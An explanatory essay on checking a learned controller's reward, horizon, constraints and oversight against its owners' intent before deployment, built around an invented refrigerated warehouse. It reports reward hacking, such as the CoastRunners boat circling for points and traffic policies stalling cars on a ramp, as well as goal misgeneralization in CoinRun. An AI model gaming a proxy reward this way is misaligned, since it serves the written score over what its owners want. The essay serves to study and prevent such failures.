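# Checking a learned controller's rewards and constraints against what its owners want, before deployment

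## What a learned controller is told to do, and whose intent counts

A learned controller is a decision rule that repeatedly chooses actions in a physical or organisational process, and that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Researchers have built such rules for cooling plants, fusion reactors and cars. Most come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a computer tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and shifts towards the actions that score well over time. People choose how to calculate that number, how far ahead it counts, how to treat chance, which limits apply and who may step in. Together, these choices make up the controller's specification.

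The people responsible for the process also have an intent, which is what they would choose between possible outcomes if they saw and understood them, whether or not they have written it down. A controller can fully meet its specification and still produce results that none of these people wanted, so they should check for this before the controller runs a real process.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the chiller plants, which cool the water for air conditioning, at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it read about 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings. Over three months at each site, it alternated days with the ordinary rule-based controller and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning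 For Economics* (2026) rightly notes that this is evidence from two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The 2022 paper is still an unusually candid account of putting a building's requirements into a form that a computer can optimise.

### An invented warehouse

In a smaller, invented case, a controller sets the cooling in a refrigerated warehouse each hour. The stock is worth $400,000 and spoils if it spends more than 4 hours in a row above −15 °C. A compressor, the machine that drives the refrigeration, costs $60,000 to replace.

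The controller's reward is minus the sum of the energy cost in dollars and $200 for each degree-hour above −15 °C. A degree-hour is one degree too warm for one hour. An operations manager is responsible for the energy bill and a quality manager for the stock. The reward includes neither the $400,000 nor the $60,000.

### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. In the invented warehouse, a step is an hour and the action is a cooling level. The state might include the air temperature, the weather and the price of electricity. The rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state is called its policy. A policy can either fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

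After every action, the process moves to a new state and the reward function assigns a number to that step. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Designers usually discount the sum by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Delay makes no difference when γ is 1, but when γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its undiscounted value.

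The standard formal model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. Many authors also include a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

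That assumption is easy to break by accident. In the invented warehouse, using temperature alone as the state would break it, because a store in its first hour at −14 °C faces very different risks from one in its fourth. The state also needs a count of the hours already spent above the line. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 measurements do not necessarily satisfy the assumption, as is common in applied work.

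Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With limits on actions and on later states, as in the chiller plants, the problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y,\;\; c(s_t,\ldots,s_{T_c})\le u$$

Here π is the policy, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *T* is the last step counted. E is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by probability. The first condition keeps each action *a*ₜ between a lower and an upper limit. The second keeps some function *c* of the future states, such as the highest water temperature up to step *T*_c, below a ceiling *u*.

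Many training methods alternate between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. In the chiller plants, neural networks learned from past operation to predict the energy use and sensor readings that would follow each action. At every step the software generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, discarded those predicted to breach a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the best energy score. The networks were retrained daily on all the data collected so far. The procedure does not check whether energy was the right thing to minimise. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

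### The five parts of a specification

The specification has five parts, and the formula already contains most of them. The first is the reward. The second is the horizon, meaning the last step *T* together with the discount factor. The third is the risk measure, a rule that turns a spread of possible results into one number. The formula uses the plain average, written E, which is so common a choice that designers often don't notice they have made it. The fourth is the set of hard constraints, the conditions that the owners intend never to trade against reward. The fifth, which is outside the formula, is the set of rules for who may set the objective, approve release, and override, stop or change the controller.

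All five appear in the chiller plants. The reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step. For the horizon, Luo and colleagues dropped discounting and averaged power use over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than a discount factor. The closest thing to a risk measure was a penalty that lowered an action's score when the neural networks disagreed about its energy use. There were 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. For intervention, the team modified the building's management system so that it could switch safely between the learned controller and the old rules, and control went back to the old rules whenever no safe action was available.

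Published work often fails to describe the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues treat any such omission as a warning sign that the designers may not have thought the problem through.

### Validation and verification

Verification checks that the controller meets the specification as written, while validation checks that the specification matches what the owners want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, take this distinction from an IEEE software engineering standard, under which validation checks whether a product "solves the right problems". Modellers of physical systems define validation a little differently, and some engineers doubt that the two activities are separate.

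A boat-racing experiment shows why the separation matters for learned controllers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei and his co-workers trained a controller to play the video game CoastRunners in 2016. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race ahead of the other boats. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing.

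The trained controller found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The controller scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Judged against the written objective, the controller passed with a high score. More verification would only have confirmed this, since the controller earned its score under the rules of the game. The defect was the choice of score as the objective, and the only way to see it was to compare the controller's behaviour with what the researchers had wanted from a racing boat.

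Hurley and colleagues base their experiment on the same logic, that a single behaviour that meets the specification but violates the intent shows the specification is invalid. Good behaviours, however many there are, are much weaker evidence that it is valid, because there may still be a bad one that nobody has thought of. The people in their experiment, who had to judge specifications written in formal logic, were right only 65% of the time.

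Hurley and colleagues point out that most engineering effort has gone into verification. They contrast this with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's remark that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. Her remark is an expert's generalisation rather than a count, and it concerns hand-written software, whereas learned controllers have an additional way to go wrong.

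### Faults in the specification and faults in learning

A controller can also learn the wrong policy from the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, which is exactly what the researchers intended. In every training level, the coin was at the far right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

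"Reach the coin" and "go right" had produced the same return throughout training, so the reward gave no reason to learn one and not the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a tidy way to hold the cases apart. They distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they write down, and from the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. CoastRunners has a gap between the ideal and the design. CoinRun has a gap between the design and the behaviour. (Talk of a system's "goal" is shorthand here. Shah and colleagues are explicit that their definition requires no inner representation of a goal and no desire.)

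A practical test is to calculate the bad trajectory's return under the written specification and compare it with the return of the trajectory the owners would have preferred. If the bad trajectory scores higher, the specification is at fault. If it scores lower, the specification ranked the two correctly and the training failed. Circling the lagoon outscored the human players, which points to the specification, while running past the coin scored zero, which points to the training.

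These failures need different remedies. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues kept the reward and changed the training levels; placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the result. More boat races would not have helped in CoastRunners, because more training on that score makes the agent better at circling. The designers must change what earns points or, as Dharna and colleagues observe, change the environment, since the same score might have worked on a course with no lagoon. A warehouse operator can't do much about the physics of heat, so they have to change the reward or the constraints.

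*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why such a small share of levels can matter. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a substitute such as "go right" call for different behavior in only a fraction α of training situations. A policy that pursues the substitute loses nothing in the other situations, so its average return is at most α below the best. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the policy that pursues the substitute.

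Their remedy is to find the situations in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and to train on those. In their experiments, this made the fault less common but did not eliminate it. They state that the remedy assumes the reward is reliable in exactly those rare situations. Where it isn't, the extra training pushes the policy further towards the wrong result. Shah and colleagues therefore advise getting the reward right before trying to prevent faults of learning.

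*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults at once. Sometimes nobody can tell which fault a system has. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store although its developers had trained it to be harmless. Perhaps training included few such questions, and the model carried over a habit of being informative. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers of this kind. The test above can't be applied without a record of what the reward was in those cases.

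### Whose intent

Either kind of fault can exist only if there is someone whose intent the controller ought to serve. The decision owner is the person or body with authority over the decisions the controller will make. In the invented warehouse, that is whichever manager or board has the final say on how the building is cooled. An outcome owner is a named person who answers for one particular result, and naming these owners is itself a method of validation. The invented warehouse has two outcome owners, the operations manager for the bill and the quality manager for the stock, and nobody yet answers for the compressor.

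The engineer who writes the reward is often not one of these people. In the chiller plants, the facility managers knew what the buildings needed, but writing it down took the engineers' expertise. Luo and colleagues found that a manager could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but could hardly list every rule in advance because managers had never had to state them so rigorously. The team also found it very hard to get anyone to assign a specific penalty to a breach.

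The $200 in the hypothetical warehouse is a penalty of this kind. It sets how much electricity a degree of warmth is worth, so whoever enters the number is making a business decision.

Common practice makes the problem worse. Shi and Knox (2026) write in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that reward design remains largely restricted to experts, who commonly proceed by trial and error. Knox and colleagues, on anecdotal evidence, describe the usual routine as training a policy, judging subjectively whether it looks right, and adjusting. When the engineer does the judging, the controller ends up fitted to the engineer's idea of good behaviour. That idea may be sensible, but the engineer is not the person accountable for spoiled stock.

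*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) distinguishes a stakeholder, who has the objectives, from a facilitator, who helps turn them into measurable quantities. Language models played both roles in the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how human managers would fare. Still, one finding suggests that giving engineers a thorough written description of the objective may not be enough. When the researchers asked a language model to write a reward function directly, an extremely detailed description of the objective often produced a reward no closer to the true one than no description did.

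Asking the owners what they want can also give a wrong answer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a stakeholder's preferences, but notes that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the stakeholder believes. Intent therefore means what the owners would choose if they saw and understood the outcomes, not simply what they said they wanted.

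People other than the owners also have a stake in what the controller does. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents, and note that the weight due to each may differ by region. Most of these people have no authority over the controller, so their interests enter the specification only if an owner or the law puts them there. Among the owners, the operations manager and the quality manager can each speak for one result. If they disagree about how much electricity to use to keep the store colder, the decision owner has to settle it, preferably before an engineer does so by default.

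## How a reward function departs from what its owner wants

In the invented warehouse, suppose the store spends five consecutive hours at −11 °C, which is 4 degrees above the limit. The controller's penalty is $4,000, or $200 for each of the 20 degree-hours. But the stock spoils after more than 4 hours above the limit, and the owner loses $400,000. The reward understates the loss a hundredfold, and a controller trained on it will let the stock spoil whenever that saves more than $4,000 of electricity. On most days it can't save that much, so the fault could go unnoticed until a severe spike in power prices.

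No single price per degree-hour makes the penalty match the loss in every case, because spoilage depends on how many warm hours come in a row, while degree-hours also count how warm those hours are and add up even when they are days apart. Multiplying the penalty by a hundred, to $20,000 per degree-hour, gives the right amount for this event. But it also charges $20,000 for a single harmless hour at −14 °C, and only $50,000 for five hours at −14.5 °C, which ruin the stock.

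A reward can therefore be wrong in several ways, and raising a number repairs only some of them.

### An outcome left out

An optimiser gives no weight to outcomes missing from the reward. The invented warehouse's reward has no term for compressor wear, so a policy that switches the compressor on and off all day to follow the electricity price isn't penalised for the wear, even if it brings forward a $60,000 replacement. Training therefore favours extra wear wherever it saves a dollar of electricity.

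Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately built examples of this. They wrote a "true" reward for each of four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), and nine faulty versions in total. They trained policies on the faulty rewards and scored those policies on the true ones.

In the pandemic simulation, which used population and infection data from Austin, Texas, the policy sets how strict social distancing should be. One faulty reward covered public health and the economy but omitted political cost. Policies with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so the larger policies scored well on both health and the economy. But their restrictions began before people could see any sign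 of an outbreak, which the researchers judged likely to cause unrest.

Their insulin example is more debatable. The faulty reward was for minimising a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was for minimising the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Whether the faulty reward omits an outcome depends on whose intent the controller ought to serve. It omits something vital for a patient who can't afford insulin, but a patient with good insurance might call it the right reward.

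### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of one they care about but can't easily measure. Degree-hours are a proxy for the condition of the stock. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Economists study the same problem in pay schemes, where an employer can reward only what it can observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that this problem closely resembles that of writing a reward function.

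In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and a trained policy controls some of them. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, and average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. Average journey time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck there.

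Across the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell in five cases as the networks grew, and in four of these it fell abruptly at some size. The researchers call such a drop a phase transition. It matters for validation because testing a small, weak controller may not reveal how a stronger one will behave with the same reward. Other kinds of strength also hurt. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more accurate infection testing tended to lower it in the pandemic simulation.

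Stronger optimisation doesn't always do harm. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true objective does not reliably screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations in most of the cases where the true reward fell. The exception was speed on the merging highway, where the correlation was negative. The correlation between two rewards also depends on the behaviour under which it is measured. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a clear positive link between speed and short journeys in the same kind of traffic simulation, but they measured it under a model of ordinary human driving,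 whereas Pan and colleagues used policies from their own training runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this. They begin with a base policy, such as typical human driving or the rules now in use, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right]>0$$

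Here *R̃* is the written reward, *R* is the true one, *J* is the discounted average reward per step under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for *R̃* earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. It also sets a practical threshold, since nobody should install a controller that does worse than the old rules.

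In the hypothetical warehouse, the base policy would be the existing thermostat rules. If those rules never let the store stay warm for long, spoilage never appears in the records, and the written reward and the true cost correlate strongly because both vary with the electricity bill. That correlation is not evidence about how well the reward handles five-hour warm spells, since the old rules never produced one.

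Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the new policy strays from the base policy. They prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy and true rewards are more strongly correlated. The penalty is based on the difference in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only the actions chosen in a given state can miss a small change that leads to very different states. The method beat unregularised training in all four of their realistic settings, which included traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Its drawback is that the controller has to stay fairly close to the base policy, so owners give up some of the improvement they wanted from a learned controller.

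Recent benchmarks still contain proxies that fail in this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 trained policies for simulated robots. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated the movements and judged all nine unnatural. Few people would dispute their judgment of a robot in a simulated care task that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. To check whether training had simply found odd solutions, the researchers also wrote two movement scripts by hand. One hopped backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores on tasks meant to reward walking and crawling, which indicates that the fault is in the reward.

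*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy score reflects real quality early in training but later comes mainly from superficial features. The paper calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the developers' true objective. The degree-hour penalty is misspecified by that standard because it ranks five hours at −14.5 °C above one hour at −11 °C.

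### Hints mistaken for goals

Designers also often reward intermediate steps that nobody wants for their own sake, a practice called reward shaping. They do this because spoiled stock, for example, is rare, so a controller whose reward depends only on spoilage has almost nothing to learn from.

Suppose an engineer wants the controller in the invented warehouse to cool the store in advance, and adds $30 to the reward for each hour the store is below −20 °C. If the extra cooling costs $25 an hour, the best policy under this reward is to run it round the clock for a profit of $5 an hour, even though the engineer meant the bonus only to encourage cooling in advance.

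One form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays only for changes in it:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where *s′* is the next state. Added up along an endless trajectory, almost all of the extra payments cancel. Each later state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, on departure. Only the starting state's potential remains:

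$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In the invented warehouse, a potential of $30 below −20 °C and zero elsewhere would add about $30 to the reward when the temperature enters the cold range, subtract $30 when it leaves, and add nothing while it stays there.

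Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this result in 1999. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* extends it from the best policy to the whole ranking of behaviour, and shows that the ranking is guaranteed to hold only between options that share a distribution of starting states. Runs that stop after a fixed time also need care, because no later step cancels the last state's potential. Designers can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end.

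Most shaping in practice doesn't take this form. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid game. The character has to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, eating works only when the character isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every available algorithm, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward.

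One participant set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they look like a reasonable ranking of the four conditions. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, so a character walking to it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again on the way. A hungry character that stays at the water collects 0.3 a step at no risk.

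Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants picked reward numbers by rating how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. This was the main reason 16 of the 30 submitted rewards failed to express the task. The researchers checked each reward by directly computing a near-optimal policy for it, so slow or unlucky learning can't explain the failures. Most of the faults were easy to miss, because 25 of the 30 rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners.

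### Wrong weights

A reward function can include every outcome that matters and still weight them wrongly. Suppose the engineers at the example warehouse added a $1 penalty for each compressor start, when each start causes $10 of wear. The controller would switch the compressor on and off too often, though less often than with no penalty.

Pan and colleagues found that wrong weights did less damage than wrong quantities. True reward fell as the neural networks grew for one of the four rewards that had only their weights wrong, and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in only part of the road network. Nine rewards that the researchers invented can't establish a general rule, but they suggest asking what a reward omits before arguing over its weights.

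Getting a reward function's weights right is tedious because a change that fixes behaviour in one situation often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which people set weights separately for each situation, and statistical inference then finds common weights that would explain all of those choices. In two experiments, one with grid mazes and one with a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one set of weights for all the situations together. The inferred weights also had 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best achievable true reward) in situations that participants hadn't seen.

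For the invented warehouse, this would mean asking about a heat wave, a price spike and a loading door left open as separate cases. One limit is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants in the maze experiment the ideal behaviour and asked them to reproduce it, whereas a warehouse manager first has to decide what the ideal behaviour is. The method also helps most when each situation involves only some of the competing concerns.

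### Tuning until the reward fits one algorithm

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All 8 driving-research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues also reported using trial and error. The behaviour an engineer sees depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward, so repeated adjustment can produce a reward that works only with that algorithm and those settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting.

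To see how common this is, they tested 5,196 rewards in the hunger game. They trained ten controllers on each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the characters went without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the controller's estimates, gave an agreement of 0.11. One reward scored 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another.

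These scores add up performance over all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning ranks low even if the final policy is good. They therefore somewhat overstate the problem for someone deciding whether to deploy a finished controller.

The 30 participants had the same trouble. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The evidence comes from one-hour sessions with one small game, and nobody has repeated the study on an industrial process. Still, if the engineers at the invented warehouse later switch to a newer algorithm, they should check the controller's behaviour again, even if the reward hasn't changed.

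Engineers now use language models for much of this tuning, and the models can go through many more rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because they mostly change the coefficients of an existing formula. If the first formula leaves out the compressor, changing the coefficients won't add a term for it.

### Sincere rewards built on false beliefs

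The owner can also value every outcome correctly but misunderstand how the process works. Suppose the quality manager at the invented warehouse believes that the store always recovers within an hour of a fault. If that were true, a five-hour warm spell couldn't happen, and $200 per degree-hour would be a sensible charge for small lapses. But if a full store takes six hours to recover, the $200 is off by a factor of 100. Asking the manager to recheck it wouldn't help, because the mistake is about how long the store takes to recover.

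*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a partial solution, which is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. For example, a car's reward written for dry roads gives little evidence of what the designer wants on wet ones. The method infers which true objectives could have led someone to write that reward for those situations, then plans cautiously wherever those objectives differ.

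Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that this doesn't go far enough, because it still looks for one true reward that holds in both the imagined situation and the real one. They start from the owner's expectations about which states the controller should reach or avoid, and how often. An owner accepts a reward if the policies it leads to would meet all these expectations in the world as the owner believes it to be. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real world breaks one of them.

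The main example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The owner mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward the owner would accept therefore makes the machine press the switch the owner believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state.

This proof depends on the owner being able to reward only the pressing of a switch. Rewards in the set-up attach to actions, and the machine can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward for arriving safely would have worked whichever switch led there. Owners can therefore protect themselves against some false beliefs by rewarding results rather than particular actions. This doesn't help with a result they believe is impossible, since they are unlikely to include it in the reward function.

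Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a method in which the machine questions the owner. It compares the owner's beliefs with the real environment, works out which states the owner might want to reach or avoid, and asks about those that affect the plan. In one set of simulated grids with 121 squares, it needed about 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, violated between one and six expectations on average, depending on the grid. The comparison favours the questioning method because it starts with an exact description of the owner's beliefs. In a real warehouse, finding out what the quality manager believes about recovery times would be most of the work.

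### When one reward can express a preference

Even correct beliefs and careful design don't guarantee that a suitable reward exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They consider someone's preferences between histories (records of everything that happened in a run) and between gambles over histories. A reward and discount can reproduce these preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

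Four of the conditions come from expected utility theory. Given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good, and the preferences never run in a circle. Mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

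The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step. The value *u* of a history that begins with step *t* and continues as *h* then takes the familiar form:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Ordinary preferences can violate these conditions. If the operations manager and the quality manager rank outcomes differently and nobody has resolved the disagreement, they have no joint preference for a reward to express. An owner who would not accept even a tiny chance of losing the stock in return for cheaper power has preferences that violate continuity, and no finite penalty can represent them.

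An example from Bowling and colleagues shows that limits on averages can break independence. Suppose the owners want the highest average profit, provided that the average safety margin is at least zero. Option A has an average profit of ½ and a margin of 0. Option B has a profit of 1 and a margin of −1, so B is unacceptable and the owners choose A. Now suppose they must choose between two coin flips, one between A and C and the other between B and C, where option C has no profit and a margin of 1. The flip with A averages ¼ in profit, while the flip with B averages ½ with a margin of exactly 0. Both flips are acceptable, so the owners now choose the one with B.

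*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some simple instructions also can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is a machine with two states and two actions that is told to choose a different action in each state. It can obey in two ways. If a reward makes both optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so disobeying by choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the condition about time. In the paper's other kind of counterexample, the instruction concerns a state that the machine never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a real preference, because obeying and disobeying lead to identical histories.

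The known repair for the first kind is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the invented warehouse, this means adding the number of consecutive warm hours. A single charge of $400,000 when that number passes four then reflects the cost of spoilage correctly.

In the theorem, both the reward and the discount come from the person's preferences, and the discount can differ from one step to the next. An engineer who picks one convenient discount factor for every step is therefore making another assumption about what the owner wants.

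## How the time horizon changes what the controller prefers

Suppose the engineers at the invented warehouse repair the reward by adding the missing $60,000 cost of a failed compressor, and set γ to 0.99 per hour. The controller then finds a way to switch the compressor that saves $1 of electricity an hour but breaks the machine after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The owner would save $1,000 and lose $60,000. This still increases the total reward under the written objective, because discounting shrinks the savings to about $100 and the cost of the failure to $2.59.

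The reward now includes the right price for the compressor, but the time horizon removes almost all of that price's effect. Four settings determine the horizon: the discount factor, the length of a time step, the length of a training episode and the rule that ends an episode. Engineers often choose these settings to make training easier, but each one can change which policy is best.

### The discount factor

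A reward *t* steps away has the weight γᵗ. Let *H* be the sum of these weights over an endless run, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Multiplying *H* by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γ*H* = *H* − 1, and therefore:

$$H=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. An endless stream of $1 rewards, one per step, has the same discounted total as the first 1/(1−γ) of them counted in full. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and when γ is close to 1, a reward exactly at the horizon keeps about 37% of its value.

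For the invented compressor, which fails after 1,000 hours, the choice of γ has these effects:

| γ per hour | Effective horizon | What the $60,000 failure counts as | Hourly saving that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 hours | $2.59 | 2.6 cents |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | $22,062 | $35 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 hours | $54,290 | $57 |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | $60,000 | $60 |

A business reasonably prefers money sooner because it can earn interest on it. But an interest rate of 8% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.999991 per hour. Even a γ of 0.9999 per hour makes a dollar a year away worth 42 cents, equivalent to 140% annual interest. Discounting can also account for the chance that the process stops. If that chance is 1% at each step, γ = 0.99 gives later rewards the right weight, but a warehouse's chance of closing in any given hour is usually lower than that.

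In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that standard algorithms typically fix the discount factor γ at 0.99 or 0.995. They treat γ as part of the problem when the objective is itself discounted. When the objective is a long-run total, they treat a γ below 1 as an estimation choice that accepts some bias in return for less noise. An owner should know which of these a proposed γ represents.

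### The length of one time step

The discount applies once per step, so changing the length of a step changes how much time the horizon covers. Suppose the engineers let the invented controller act every five minutes instead of every hour, and leave γ at 0.99. The effective horizon is still 100 steps, but it now covers 8 hours and 20 minutes instead of 100 hours.

Suppose also that $500 of extra electricity now would prevent a compressor failure 100 hours away. With hourly steps, the failure counts as about $21,960, so the controller spends the $500. With five-minute steps, the failure is 1,200 steps away and counts as 35 cents, so the controller lets the compressor fail.

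To keep the same preference, the engineers have to raise γ to the power of one twelfth, which gives about 0.99916. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) scales γ this way in all its comparisons, including for an algorithm that gets no other correction, to prevent "unfair shortsightedness".

Rewards that build up over time need scaling too. The $200 per degree-hour has to become $16.67 per degree for each five-minute step, or the penalty for warm air will be twelve times what it was before. The $60,000 for a compressor failure must stay the same, because the failure happens once, whatever the step length.

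### Preferences that reverse

With a constant γ, the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them. Many people don't behave like this. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give the example of a choice between $1 on one day and $1.10 on the next. With a constant γ, the choice is the same whether the first day is today or a year away. With hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *t* days away the weight 1/(1+*kt*), the choice can change. If *k* = 1, tomorrow's $1.10 is worth only 55 cents today, so the person takes the dollar. A year ahead, the weights are 1/366 and 1/367, so the person prefers to wait for the $1.10.

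In the invented warehouse, suppose an overhaul costs $1,000 and becomes 10% more expensive with each day of delay. Under this rule, a controller planning a year ahead prefers to do the overhaul on the due date rather than the day after. But if it measures delay from the current day, on the due date it compares $1,000 now with $1,100 tomorrow, which counts as only $550. It postpones the overhaul and makes the same comparison the next day at a higher price.

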